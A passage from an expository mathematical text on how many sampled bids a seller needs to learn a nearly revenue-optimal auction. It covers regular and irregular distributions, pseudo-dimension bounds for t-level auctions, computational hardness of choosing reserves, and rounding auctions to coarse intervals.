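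With one bidder, a wrong slope matters only if it changes the price, but with several, the seller compares their estimated virtual values, so an error in Anna's can change whether Ben wins. Suppose Anna's records are the five above and Ben's are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which give him virtual values of −6, 1, 3, 4 and 8. Anna bids 4 and Ben bids 5. If Anna's records include the 10, her virtual value is −0.5, so Ben wins and pays 4. Without the 10, her virtual value is 4 and his is 3, so she wins. The seller also picks the highest of several noisy estimates, which favours bidders whose virtual values she has overestimated.

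### Different regular distributions

Cole and Roughgarden were the first to bound the number of records that this kind of auction needs when bidders' distributions differ. They consider one item and regular distributions, which may be unbounded. The plain procedure gives the highest record a virtual value equal to itself, because no record lies above it, and this can be far too high. For a bidder who accepts a price $p$ with probability $1/(p+1)$, the true virtual value is −1 at every value, while the highest of $N$ records is typically around $N$. The seller therefore discards a small share $\xi$ of each bidder's highest records before she draws the hull. She also places the $j$-th highest record at sale probability $(2j-1)/(2N)$ instead of $j/N$, and if a new bid exceeds all the records she has kept, she uses the bid itself as its virtual value.

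They prove that this auction earns at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the optimal revenue once $N$ is of the order of

$$\frac{n^{10}}{\varepsilon^{7}}\ln^3\frac n\varepsilon .$$

The exponents come from three quantities, all of which have to be small.

The estimated virtual value at a given bid may be far from the true one, so the proof instead shows that it is close to the true virtual value at a slightly different sale probability, larger or smaller by a factor of about $1+\Delta$. This shift can produce a wrong winner only when two bidders' virtual values are nearly equal, so that one bidder's sale probability lies in a narrow range set by the other's bid. For each pair of bidders, this happens with probability of order $\Delta$. There are about $n^2$ pairs, and each may lose up to the optimal revenue, so $\Delta$ has to be about $\varepsilon/n^2$.

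The estimate also carries an error that the shift doesn't remove. The seller is measuring the slope of a curve over a stretch of relative length $\Delta$. If she knows the heights at both ends to within a factor of $1+\nu$, the slope at sale probability $q$ is uncertain by about

$$\frac{\nu}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{r}{q},$$

where $r$ is the most she could earn from that bidder alone. Averaged over $q$ and added up over bidders, this costs about $n\nu/\Delta$ of the optimal revenue, up to a logarithm. So $\nu$ has to be about $\varepsilon\Delta/n$, which is $\varepsilon^2/n^3$.

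The third quantity is the discarded share $\xi$. The seller's virtual values are unreliable when a bid falls in the discarded range. The chance that one of $n$ bids does so is about $n\xi$, so $\xi$ must be about $\varepsilon/n$. Errors in the reserve prices lose no more revenue than the terms already counted. To estimate a sale probability as small as $\xi$ to within a factor of $1+\nu$, the seller needs about $1/(\xi\nu^2)$ records. The proof uses a further factor of $1/\nu$ to make this hold at all sale probabilities at once. Substituting the values of $\xi$ and $\nu$ gives $1/(\xi\nu^3)=n^{10}/\varepsilon^7$.

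For two bidders and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about ten billion records per bidder, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound is a poor guide to how many records a real seller needs, and later analyses lowered it greatly. It mattered in 2014 because it was polynomial and applied to an auction that a seller can compute by sorting lists and drawing hulls.

### More bidders need more records each

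Cole and Roughgarden list three easier problems in which the number of records needed per bidder doesn't depend on the number of bidders, so it isn't obvious that it should in general. If the seller has unlimited copies, she can set each bidder's price separately. If all bidders share one regular distribution, a number of samples that depends only on $\varepsilon$ is enough. If she needs only a quarter of the optimal revenue, one record per bidder is enough, even when the bidders' distributions differ.

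A seller who wants nearly all the revenue is in a different position, as shown by a case in which the bids that matter most are higher than anything in the records. The case starts with the bidder who accepts a price $p$ with probability $1/(p+1)$ and caps his value at some $H$, so that any higher value becomes exactly $H$. His distribution is still regular, with a virtual value of −1 below the cap and $H$ at the cap. A coin toss determines each bidder's cap, which is about $2N$ on heads and a random point between about $N$ and $2N$ on tails. The bidders' distributions are identical below $N$, and each bidder's value exceeds $N$ only about once in $N$ draws, so more than a third of the time a list of $N$ records contains no such value.

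Suppose that $N$ is 1,000 and exactly two bidders bid above it, one 1,300 and the other 1,600, and that neither has a record that high. One is at his cap, so his virtual value equals his bid. The other is below his cap, so his virtual value is −1. The seller can't tell which is which. Her best guess is that the lower bidder is at his cap, because a bidder at his cap tends to have the lower value of the two, but she is wrong one time in three.

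Two of the $n$ bidders both have values above $N$ with probability of order $(n/N)^2$, and choosing the wrong one loses about $N$ in revenue, so the expected loss is of order $n^2/N$. The optimal revenue is at most about $n$, because each bidder's value reaches its cap about once in $N$ draws, and the bidder then pays about $N$. The seller therefore loses a fraction of order $n/N$ of the optimal revenue, and reducing this to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $n/\varepsilon$ samples per bidder. The argument applies to every way of turning samples into an auction, but it requires at least two bidders with different distributions.

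For distributions with a monotone hazard rate, the same construction with capped exponentials gives a bound of $n/\sqrt{\varepsilon\ln n}$. This bound is weaker because a bidder's virtual value below the cap is only 1 less than his bid, so a wrong guess loses less revenue. Cole and Roughgarden also cover the cases in between, calling a distribution $\alpha$-strongly regular if its virtual value rises at least $\alpha$ times as fast as the value, so that $\alpha=0$ is regularity and $\alpha=1$ is a monotone hazard rate. For a fixed $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 and enough bidders, the seller needs on the order of $n/\varepsilon^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ records.

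In much of the earlier work on simple auctions, a seller could get a good share of the optimal revenue while knowing almost nothing about the distributions, or while ignoring competition between bidders. Cole and Roughgarden conclude that she has to know the distributions in detail to get more than some constant fraction, below 1, of the optimal revenue. The fraction that their proof identifies is very close to 1, though. They prove that with $n$ bidders and $N\ge n$ records per bidder, she loses at least $n/(96e^3N)$ of the optimal revenue on some regular distributions, which is 0.05 per cent at $N=n$. So a seller with $n$ or fewer records per bidder can't be sure of 99.95 per cent, but this theorem doesn't exclude a guarantee of 99 per cent from very little data.

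### Identical bidders with irregular values

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2015), in *Ironing in the Dark*, make the opposite trade-off, allowing any distribution on $[0,H]$, including irregular ones, but requiring all $n$ bidders to share it. The seller then knows most of the optimal auction before seeing any samples. All bidders have the same nondecreasing ironed virtual value function, so ranking them by ironed virtual value is the same as ranking them by bid, apart from ties. She has to learn only the reserve price and the ranges of bids to treat as tied.

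If the distribution is regular, there are no such ranges, and the optimal single-item auction is a second-price auction with a reserve. If it is irregular, the ranges matter a lot. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give an example with ten bidders, each with a value of 5 with probability 1/10 and a value of 1 otherwise. The optimal auction treats all bids from 1 up to but not including 5 as tied and breaks the tie at random. If exactly one bidder has value 5, that bidder pays 4.6 on average, because a lower bid would have won only one time in ten. Expected revenue is about 3.45, compared with 2.06 for an ordinary second-price auction.

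If the seller's estimate of the upper end is slightly too high, 5 falls inside the tied range. Every bid is then tied, and the item goes to a random bidder for 1, which is much less than she would earn without ironing. If her estimate is slightly too low, she loses almost nothing, so she should err on the low side.

Their algorithm does this by lowering the whole revenue curve. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of $N$ samples that lies above any value is within

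$$h=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the true probability, for all values at once. The seller subtracts $h$ from every estimated sale probability, draws the concave hull of the resulting revenue curve, and treats bids as tied wherever the hull lies above the curve. The peak gives the reserve. The highest records, whose shares are below $h$, drop out. In the five-record example, subtracting 0.2, the weight of one record, gives exactly the virtual values that came from deleting the 10.

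The proof compares revenue curves rather than virtual values. In a second-price auction without a reserve, each bidder's threshold is the highest rival bid, which he exceeds with a probability $\theta$ that depends on the rivals' bids. The expected revenue from him is therefore the average of $R(\theta)$, the height of the revenue curve. When the bidders are identical, $\theta$ is distributed as the smallest of $n-1$ uniform draws from [0,1], whatever $F$ is. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that adding tied ranges and a reserve changes revenue exactly as if the auction stayed the same and the curve were made straight across each tied range and flat beyond the reserve. The revenues of the optimal and learned auctions therefore differ only through their curves, and the seller loses at most $n$ times the largest vertical gap between those curves by using the learned auction.

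This replaces a problem about slopes with one about heights, and heights are easy to estimate. Moving a sale probability by $2h$, the distance between the lowest and highest curves that fit the data, changes the height by at most $2hH$. With a small correction for rounding, the seller's total loss is at most $3nhH$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, so she gets within an additive $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with about

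$$\frac{n^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

samples from the common distribution. For ten bidders, values up to 1, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the exact formula gives about 166,000 samples, or 16,600 past auctions with ten bids each. Roughgarden and Schrijvers left open whether the number has to grow with $n$ at all.

The same bound holds for any matroid constraint, since the greedy rule needs only the order of the bids, and for position auctions, in which advertisers compete for slots that attract different numbers of clicks. It does not extend to a constraint like the hall, where A excludes B and C, because the seller has to compare A's virtual value with the sum of B's and C's, so the sizes of the virtual values matter as well as their order. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also consider a seller who starts with no records and adds the bids from each auction. Over $T$ auctions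 her total loss is of order $H\sqrt{nT\log T}$, if bidders do not shade their bids to influence later auctions.

When bidders have different distributions, the order of their bids no longer determines who should win, even for one item. Ben's threshold is the bid at which his virtual value matches Anna's, and a tiny change in her bid can move it a long way. Take the Anna whose density jumps at 1, and let Ben's value be uniform on [0,2], so that his virtual value is $2v-2$. To win, Ben must pay his reserve of 1 if she bids just under 1, but 1.45 if she bids 1. Gonczarowski and Nisan show that this matters to a seller who simplifies the auction by looking only at which interval of width $\varepsilon$ each bid falls in. If the bidders have the same distribution, she can simplify the optimal auction this way and lose less than $\varepsilon$ on every profile of bids. But they also construct two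 bidders with different regular distributions for whom every such auction earns less than the optimal auction on some profile, by an amount that does not shrink with $\varepsilon$.

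## Choosing from a limited class of auctions by pseudo-dimension

One grid of values cannot follow every jump in a bidder's virtual value, so Morgenstern and Roughgarden let the seller place the dividing points anywhere, separately for each bidder, and choose them by how much the resulting auction would have earned on her records. She fixes a class of truthful auctions before looking at the data, computes the average revenue each would have earned over the $N$ recorded profiles, and runs the one with the highest average. She does not estimate virtual values. If there is one bidder and the class consists of prices, this is empirical revenue maximisation.

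To balance representation error against overfitting, she needs a way to measure the flexibility of an infinite class.

### Pseudo-dimension

Let $c(v)$ be the revenue of auction $c$ on a profile $v$. Given $m$ profiles $v^1,\dots,v^m$ and a target revenue $r^j$ for each, an auction meets target $j$ if $c(v^j)\ge r^j$ and misses it otherwise. The class shatters the $m$ profiles if, for some choice of targets, each of the $2^m$ patterns of met and missed targets comes from some auction in the class. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

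The class of prices for one bidder has pseudo-dimension 2. A price $p$ earns at least a positive target $r$ from a bidder with value $v$ exactly when $r\le p\le v$. Take the values 5 and 8 with targets 2 and 4. A price of 1 misses both targets, 3 meets only the first, 4.5 meets both, and 6 meets only the second, so all four patterns occur. For three values, the prices that meet each target form an interval, and the six endpoints of these intervals cut the line into at most seven pieces. Three values require eight patterns, so no choice of targets produces them all.

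The class of all truthful auctions has infinite pseudo-dimension, because an auction that memorises the records can earn the full value on any subset of them and nothing on the rest. *Selling Joint Ads* (2024) proves the same for auctions of a single advertising slot that two buyers share.

Suppose that revenue always lies between 0 and $H$ and that the class has pseudo-dimension $d$. By a standard theorem of learning theory,

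$$N=O\!\left(\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(d\,\ln\frac H\varepsilon+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)\right)$$

samples are enough for uniform convergence to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a single auction, about $(H^2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ samples would do. For a finite list of $K$ auctions the seller has to add $\ln K$ inside the bracket, so that none of the $K$ averages is far off. An infinite class can produce only about $N^d$ patterns on $N$ profiles, which is far fewer than $2^N$ when $N$ is large, and $d$ takes over the role of $\ln K$. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2017), in *A General Theory of Sample Complexity for Multi-Item Profit Maximization*, use a sharper version without the factor $\ln(H/\varepsilon)$.

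The cap $H$ matters as much as $d$. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to contracts, which fix an agent's pay for each possible outcome of his work. Contracts with unlimited payments have essentially the same pseudo-dimension as contracts with payments of at most 1, but no finite number of samples is enough to learn a nearly optimal contract when payments are unlimited.

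The theorem holds even if bidders' values are correlated, so the seller still gets nearly the best auction in her class. She needs the values to be independent only to know that the best auction in the class is close to Myerson's.

### Auctions with a few levels per bidder

Morgenstern and Roughgarden use the class of t-level auctions. Each bidder $i$ has $t$ thresholds $\ell_{i,0}\le\ell_{i,1}\le\dots\le\ell_{i,t-1}$, and his level is the index of the highest threshold that his bid reaches. The item goes to the bidder with the highest level, and ties are broken by an order of the bidders fixed in advance. If every bidder bids below his lowest threshold, nobody wins.

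The lowest winning bid, which the winner pays, is always one of his own thresholds, and his rivals' levels determine which one:

- If no rival reaches even his own lowest threshold, the winner pays his lowest threshold.
- If a rival is on the winner's level, the winner pays the threshold for that level.
- If the winner is alone on his level, he has to beat the highest level that any rival has reached. He pays his threshold for that level if he comes before all the rivals on it in the fixed order, and his next threshold up if he does not.

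In Morgenstern and Roughgarden's example, three bidders have four thresholds each, and ties go to A before B and to B before C.

| Level | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

| Bids of A, B, C | Levels | Winner | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 0, none, none | A | 2 |
| 9, 11, 5 | 3, 3, 1 | A | 8 |
| 9, 7, 5 | 3, 1, 1 | A | 4 |
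| 5, 7, 6.5 | 1, 1, 2 | C | 6 |

In the second and fourth cases B bids highest but loses, just as Ben can lose to Anna in Myerson's auction. If the seller has placed the thresholds well, the three numbers in each row of the first table have about the same virtual value. She then chooses winners by virtual value, rounded down to one of $t$ steps.

With a single level, the item goes to the first bidder in the order who meets his threshold, and he pays that threshold. In *On the Pseudo-Dimension of Nearly Optimal Auctions*, the conference version of their paper, Morgenstern and Roughgarden add that for regular distributions the seller can break ties by bid instead, which makes a one-level auction a second-price auction with a personal reserve for each bidder.

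### Counting what the auctions can do

Adding levels lets the auction approximate the virtual values more closely, but also makes it easier to overfit the samples. Morgenstern and Roughgarden prove that the pseudo-dimension of t-level auctions for $n$ bidders is $O(nt\log(nt))$, which is at most on the order of $\log(nt)$ per threshold.

Suppose that t-level auctions shatter $m$ profiles with some set of targets. The profiles contain $nm$ values, and an auction has $nt$ thresholds. Put two auctions in the same group if their thresholds come in the same order and fall into the same gaps between the recorded values. The number of groups is at most

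$$(nt)!\,\binom{nm+nt}{nt}\ \le\ (nm+nt)^{2nt},$$

where the factorial counts the orders of the thresholds and the binomial coefficient counts the ways of slotting them in among the values.

Auctions in the same group agree on every comparison between a value and a threshold. In each profile, they therefore give every bidder the same level, choose the same winner and charge the threshold for the same bidder and level. Only the size of that threshold varies between auctions. Consider the $s$ profiles in which bidder A pays A's threshold for level 2. An auction earns the same amount on all of them, so as the threshold rises, its revenue meets their targets in order from lowest to highest. These profiles therefore show at most $s+1$ patterns instead of $2^s$. Each profile belongs to only one threshold, so the counts for different thresholds multiply, and a group produces at most $(m+1)^{nt}$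 patterns in total.

Altogether the class produces at most $(nm+nt)^{3nt}$ patterns. Shattering takes $2^m$, so

$$2^m\le (nm+nt)^{3nt},$$

and therefore $m=O(nt\log(nt))$.

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik generalise this kind of count to a rule that also covers lotteries and tariffs for several items. If an auction has $d$ parameters and, for any given profile, $h$ hyperplanes divide the parameter space into regions where revenue is linear in the parameters, then the pseudo-dimension is $O(d\log(dh))$. A t-level auction has $nt$ parameters. For a given profile there are $nt$ hyperplanes, each marking where one of a bidder's thresholds equals his value. Within each region the levels are fixed, and revenue is either zero or one of the thresholds. The rule therefore gives a pseudo-dimension of $O(nt\log(nt))$.

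### Placing thresholds by virtual value

The class must also contain a good auction. Let values lie in $[1,H]$, and suppose for the moment that the seller knows the distributions. She can put each bidder's lowest threshold at the value where his ironed virtual value reaches 0. The next $1/\varepsilon$ thresholds go where it reaches $\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon,\dots,1$, and the rest go where it reaches $1+\varepsilon$, $(1+\varepsilon)^2$ and so on up to $H$. A virtual value never exceeds the value itself, so this takes about

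$$t=\frac1\varepsilon+\log_{1+\varepsilon}H$$

levels. Steps of $\varepsilon$ all the way up would take $H/\varepsilon$.

If all virtual values are negative, neither this auction nor Myerson's sells. Otherwise, the winner of Myerson's auction is on the highest level that any bidder has reached. If he is alone there, he wins both auctions. If he shares the level, the t-level auction may pick somebody else, but the two virtual values lie within the same step, so they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ when they are below 1 and by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon$ when they are above it. Expected revenue equals the winner's expected ironed virtual value in both auctions, since the t-level auction never puts two bids with the same ironed virtual value on different levels. The t-level auction therefore earns at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the optimum, minus $\varepsilon$. The optimum is at least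 1, so the loss is at most a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of it.

Suppose Anna's value is uniform on [0,1], Ben's is uniform on [0,2], and the auction uses steps of 0.2 in virtual value. Starting from level 0, Anna's thresholds are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and so on, and Ben's are 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on. If Anna bids 0.74 and Ben bids 1.27, their virtual values are 0.48 and 0.54, so both are on level 2. If ties go to Anna, she wins and the seller gives up 0.06 of virtual value. A sharp jump in the virtual value causes no extra loss. If Anna's density instead jumps at 1, so that her virtual value rises there from about −3 to 0.9, her thresholds for 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are all exactly 1. A tiny increase in her bid then moves her from no level to level 4. An auction restricted to a grid of values that doesn't include 1 can't imitate this.

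A seller with only samples does not know these thresholds and does not need to. By uniform convergence, the t-level auction with the highest average revenue on the samples has expected revenue within $2\varepsilon$ of the best in the class, which earns at least as much as the auction just described.

### How many samples one item needs

Putting $d=O(nt\log(nt))$ into the theorem gives

$$N=O\!\left(\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(nt\log(nt)\,\log\frac H\varepsilon+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\right),$$

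which is about $H^2n/\varepsilon^3$ without the logarithms. Two factors of $1/\varepsilon$ come from estimating averages and the third from the number of levels.

For five bidders, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the seller needs $10+\ln 10/\ln 1.1\approx 34$ levels per bidder, or 170 thresholds in total, so $nt\ln(nt)$ is about 873. Multiplying by $H^2/\varepsilon^2=10{,}000$ and $\ln(H/\varepsilon)\approx 4.6$ gives about 40 million recorded profiles, ignoring constant factors. The sharper theorem reduces this to about 9 million. The constants could easily raise it again, because the counting argument as stated gives only an upper bound of about 7,800 on the pseudo-dimension.

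Without its logarithms, the bound $H^2n/\varepsilon^3$ is 500,000 here, so the logarithms multiply it by 80. Cole and Roughgarden's bound, also without logarithms, is $n^{10}/\varepsilon^7$, or about $10^{14}$. It covers regular values with no cap, while the $H^2n/\varepsilon^3$ bound covers irregular values below a cap, so neither replaces the other.

A seller with a fixed set of $N$ records can use the same analysis to choose the number of levels. For values up to 1, using $t$ levels gives a representation error of about $1/t$ and an estimation error of about $\sqrt{nt/N}$. Their sum is smallest when $t$ is on the order of $(N/n)^{1/3}$, so the best number of levels roughly doubles when the number of records grows eightfold.

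Morgenstern and Roughgarden also drop the cap for distributions with a monotone hazard rate (MHR). They use Cai and Daskalakis's result that every collection of independent MHR bidders has an anchor $\beta$. The highest value exceeds $\beta/2$ with probability at least $1-1/\sqrt e\approx 0.39$, so the optimal revenue is at least about $0.2\beta$. Values above $2\beta\log(1/\varepsilon')$, where $\varepsilon'$ is a smaller error parameter, contribute at most $36\beta\varepsilon'\log(1/\varepsilon')$ to the expected highest value. The seller estimates $\beta$ from her samples and limits each auction's revenue to that cutoff. In units of $\beta$, the cutoff is only logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon'$, and about $n/\varepsilon^3$ samples are enough. The constants are large, and these bounds guarantee that the cutoff loses less than a tenth of the optimal revenue only when $\varepsilon'$ is below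 1/10,000.

Any class that always contains a nearly optimal auction must have a pseudo-dimension that grows polynomially with the number of bidders $n$, because Cole and Roughgarden's lower bound on the number of samples grows almost linearly with $n$ even for MHR distributions.

### Matroids

Under a matroid constraint, the seller applies the greedy rule to levels instead of virtual values, breaks ties by the fixed order, and admits only bidders whose bids reach their lowest thresholds. Each winner again pays one of his own thresholds.

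The groups in the counting argument are the same as before, but the argument within a group no longer works. Several winners pay at once, so revenue on a profile is a sum of thresholds, and raising one of them no longer meets the targets in a fixed order. Morgenstern and Roughgarden describe each auction by a vector $x$ that lists its $nt$ thresholds and ends with a 1. They describe profile $j$ by a vector $y^j$ with a 1 for every threshold that some winner pays, a 0 for every other threshold, and $-r^j$ at the end. Then

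$$x\cdot y^j=\text{revenue on profile } j-r^j ,$$

so the auction passes the profile exactly when $x\cdot y^j\ge 0$. The vectors $y^j$ are the same for all auctions in a group. The patterns that a group can produce are therefore the ways in which a flat surface through the origin can split $m$ fixed points in $nt+1$ dimensions. There are at most $m^{nt+2}$ of these, and the pseudo-dimension is still $O(nt\log(nt))$.

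The bound on the representation error uses the same thresholds as for one item. The t-level auction and Myerson's auction both admit as many bidders with non-negative virtual values as will fit. In a matroid, all feasible sets that cannot be extended have the same size, so the two auctions have equally many winners. If each auction's winners are ranked by level, the greedy rule ensures that the top winner in the t-level auction has at least as high a level as the top winner in Myerson's, and likewise for the second, the third and so on. Each pair then contributes no more error than the single winner did in the one-item case. The argument depends on this matching, which fails for the hall, where A excludes B and C. For constraints like that, Morgenstern and Roughgarden's auctions assign numbers to the levels and add them up.

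Total revenue can now be as high as $nH$, and with $nH$ in place of $H$ the theorem gives about

$$\frac{H^2n^3}{\varepsilon^3}$$

samples. For the five bidders above, the full formula rises from 40 million to about 1.4 billion profiles.

Most of that increase is unnecessary for a multiplicative guarantee. With rank $k$, revenue cannot exceed $kH$, and since every value is at least 1, the seller can earn $k$ by charging 1 to each member of a largest winning set. An additive error of $k\varepsilon$ is therefore a multiplicative error of at most $\varepsilon$. The ratio of the range to the permitted error is again $H/\varepsilon$, and the number of samples falls back to about $H^2n/\varepsilon^3$. According to Chen and colleagues, later work gives matroid bounds that are tight up to logarithmic factors.

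### Counting only the auctions the seller could end up with

Pseudo-dimension measures the flexibility of the whole class, including auctions that no seller would ever pick from data. Syrgkanis (2017), in *A Sample Complexity Measure with Applications to Learning Optimal Auctions*, counts only the possible results of the learning procedure. Take any $2N$ profiles, run empirical revenue maximisation on every subset of half of them, with a fixed rule for ties, and count the different auctions that come out. The split-sample growth rate $\hat\tau(2N)$ is the largest such count over all sets of $2N$ profiles. If revenue lies between 0 and 1, the auction learned from $N$ samples has expected revenue within

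$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\hat\tau(2N)}{N}}$$

of the best in the class, on average over the samples.

Syrgkanis's proof adds $N$ imaginary fresh profiles to the seller's $N$ records. The seller's expected overestimate of her auction's revenue equals the expected difference between its average revenue on the records and on the fresh profiles. Her auction is one of at most $\hat\tau(2N)$ auctions that her learning rule could choose when given half of the pooled profiles. The proof pairs each record with a fresh profile. Swapping the two profiles in a pair doesn't change the list of possible auctions, and both orders are equally likely. The expected overestimate is therefore at most the expected maximum, over the auctions on the list, of the average revenue difference across pairs when a fair coin toss decides the sign of each difference.

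The auctions are easy to count because, as with a single price, the seller can limit herself to thresholds that equal sampled values. If each of $n$ bidders has $1/\varepsilon$ thresholds, and each threshold takes one of $N$ values, there are at most $N^{n/\varepsilon}$ possible auctions. The same reasoning gives the table's bounds for simpler classes, for bidders' values up to 1 and with constants left out.

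| Class | Possible results from $N$ profiles | Samples for an additive $\varepsilon$ | Best auction in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price, one bidder | $N$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ | optimal |
| Second-price auction, common reserve | $nN$ | $\log(n/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ | optimal for identical regular bidders |
| Second-price auction, personal reserves | $N^n$ | $n\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ | at least half the optimum for regular bidders |
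| Auction with $1/\varepsilon$ levels | $N^{n/\varepsilon}$ | $n\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^3$ | within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum |

The last line matches Morgenstern and Roughgarden's result, with explicit constants and no argument about patterns and targets. For the five bidders with 34 levels and values up to 10, the formula gives about 63 million profiles for an average estimation loss of 0.1.

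The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it holds only on average over the samples. To get a statement that holds with probability $1-\delta$, Syrgkanis multiplies the loss by $1/\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$, bringing the loss back down then takes 400 times as many samples. In the pseudo-dimension bound, the sample size depends on $\delta$ only through $\ln(1/\delta)$. The usual concentration inequality doesn't apply to Syrgkanis's procedure, because changing one record changes the list of candidate auctions. Syrgkanis leaves open whether the extra factor is necessary there. A seller can avoid it by learning an auction from each of several batches of records and testing those auctions on one further batch.

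### Finding the best auction in the class

All of these bounds assume that the seller can find the t-level auction with the highest average revenue on her records, and Morgenstern and Roughgarden give no efficient way to find it. Limiting the thresholds to sampled values makes the search finite, but with 170 thresholds and 40 million profiles, there are still more than $10^{1000}$ combinations.

The difficulty appears even with one level. *Minimizing Regret with Multiple Reserves* (Roughgarden and Wang, 2016) studies a seller who has a list of profiles and wants the personal reserves that would have earned the most in a second-price auction. The paper proves that this problem is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, there is some fraction below 1 of the best revenue that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee.

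They also give a simple algorithm that always earns at least half of the best possible revenue. For each bidder, it uses only the profiles in which he has the highest value, and picks the reserve that would have added the most to the second-highest bid there. It then compares these reserves with no reserves and keeps whichever earns more. The best possible revenue is at most the revenue without reserves plus the most that reserves could add, so the larger of these two amounts is at least half of it.

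The algorithm can miss sales to a bidder who doesn't have the highest value. For example, two bidders might have values of 10 and 0 in one profile, 0 and 1.1 in a second, and 1.1 and 1 in eight others. Without reserves the seller earns 8. The algorithm sets the first reserve at 10 and the second at 1.1, because the second bidder has the highest value only once, and these reserves earn 11.1. Reserves of 10 and 1 would earn 19. Lowering the second reserve to 1 loses 0.1 on one profile but adds eight sales, which the algorithm doesn't count because the second bidder isn't the highest in them. With more profiles of this kind, the algorithm's share of the best revenue falls towards one half.

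The search for the best auction can be approximate. Because the average revenue of every auction in the class is accurate, an auction that comes within a given fraction of the best average on the records comes within nearly the same fraction of the best on new bidders. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (2016) points out that integer-programming software often solves such problems quickly in practice, even though no algorithm does so in the worst case. It shows how a seller who starts without records can call such a solver once per auction and use level auctions that improve as bids come in. If the bidders are independent of each other and each bidder's values follow a rapidly mixing Markov process, in which past values soon stop mattering, her total loss against Myerson's auction over $T$ rounds is of order $n^{1/5}T^{9/10}$. Halving the loss per round therefore takes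 about a thousand times as many rounds.

Roughgarden and Wang's hardness result applies to arbitrary lists of profiles, in which bidders' values may be correlated in any way. When values are independent, the seller can ignore such correlations, which makes efficient algorithms possible.

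## Rounding an auction to a finite list, with an efficient algorithm

With independent values, the seller can find the best auction for her records without a hard search, because it is Myerson's auction for the product empirical distribution $\hat F$. But she has no guarantee that this auction, which could be any of infinitely many, will also earn nearly the most from new bidders.

Gonczarowski and Nisan obtain the guarantee by first computing this auction and then rounding it to one on a finite list. Their single-item procedure works for any distributions on $[0,H]$, regular or not.

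1. Compute Myerson's auction for $\hat F$.
2. Cut $[0,H]$ into intervals of width $\eta$. For each bidder and each interval, choose one value inside the interval, and treat every bid of his in that interval as if it were the chosen value.
3. Charge each winner the lowest bid with which he would still have won under the new rule.

The outcome now depends only on which interval each bid lies in. Such an auction is called coarse, and all its thresholds are multiples of $\eta$. Unlike a level auction, it can't always place a threshold exactly where a virtual value jumps, but it can still come close to the optimal revenue on average if the seller chooses the values in step 2 well.

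### Why rounding down fails

The obvious choice is the lower end of each interval. A version of this works when all bidders share one distribution, because the winner then pays the reserve, the second-highest bid or the end of a tied range, and rounding down changes each of these by less than $\eta$.

With different distributions, it can fail badly. In Gonczarowski and Nisan's two-bidder example, $H=2$ and Ben's value is uniform on [0,2], so his virtual value is $2v-2$. Anna's value lies in the last interval below 1, with density rising linearly from 0 at $1-\eta$ to $2/\eta$ at 1 (assuming $1/\eta$ is a whole number). Her distribution is regular, but because the density is almost zero at the bottom, her virtual value rises from $-\infty$ to 1 within this one interval, however narrow it is. With $\eta=0.1$, raising her bid from 0.909 to 0.919 raises her virtual value from 1/3 to 2/3, and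 the price Ben must pay to beat her rises from 1.17 to 1.33.

Now suppose the seller knows both distributions and rounds all bids down before applying the optimal auction's allocation rule. She treats every bid from Anna as $1-\eta$, where the virtual value is $-\infty$, so Anna never wins. Ben faces only his reserve of 1, and the seller earns 0.5. If she instead offered Ben the item for 1.5 and sold it to Anna for $1-\eta$ whenever he refused, she would earn $1.125-0.75\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, rounding down therefore loses at least 0.55, and narrower intervals make the loss larger. Gonczarowski and Nisan prove that the loss exceeds 1/8 for every interval width below 1/4, including widths that don't divide 1 evenly.

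Choosing the values differently can't eliminate the revenue loss on every profile. Suppose Anna and Ben bid 0.909 and 1.25 in one profile, and 0.919 and 1.5 in another. Myerson's auction sells to Ben both times, for 7/6 in the first and 4/3 in the second. A coarse auction treats Anna's two bids the same, so Ben's threshold is the same in both profiles. If the auction earns more than 1 in the first, Ben must be the buyer, since Anna never pays more than 1, and his threshold is at most 1.25. It then earns at most 1.25 in the second, which is at least 1/12 less than Myerson's auction. If it earns 1 or less in the first, it falls short there by at least 1/6.

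### Drawing a value at random from each interval

The seller only needs the revenue to be close on average, so it is enough to draw each interval's value at random from the bidder's own distribution, restricted to that interval. In the example with $\eta=0.1$, the value drawn for Anna has a negative virtual value with probability about 0.3 per cent, so she usually competes as she should.

We can see that this costs less than $\eta$ in general by changing the rule for only one interval of one bidder, say Anna's interval from $a$ to $a+\eta$.

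The expected revenue from the other bidders stays the same. If Anna bids outside the interval, nothing changes for them. If she bids inside it, the auction replaces her bid with a fresh draw from the same conditional distribution. Her value is independent of theirs, so the distribution of the thresholds they face doesn't change.

The revenue from Anna herself depends on her threshold $w$, which the other bids determine. If $w$ isn't strictly inside the interval, nothing changes for her. If it is, then one of two things happens:

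- The drawn value is at least $w$. Every bid in the interval now wins, and her threshold falls to $a$.
- The drawn value is below $w$. Every bid in the interval now loses, and her threshold rises to $a+\eta$.

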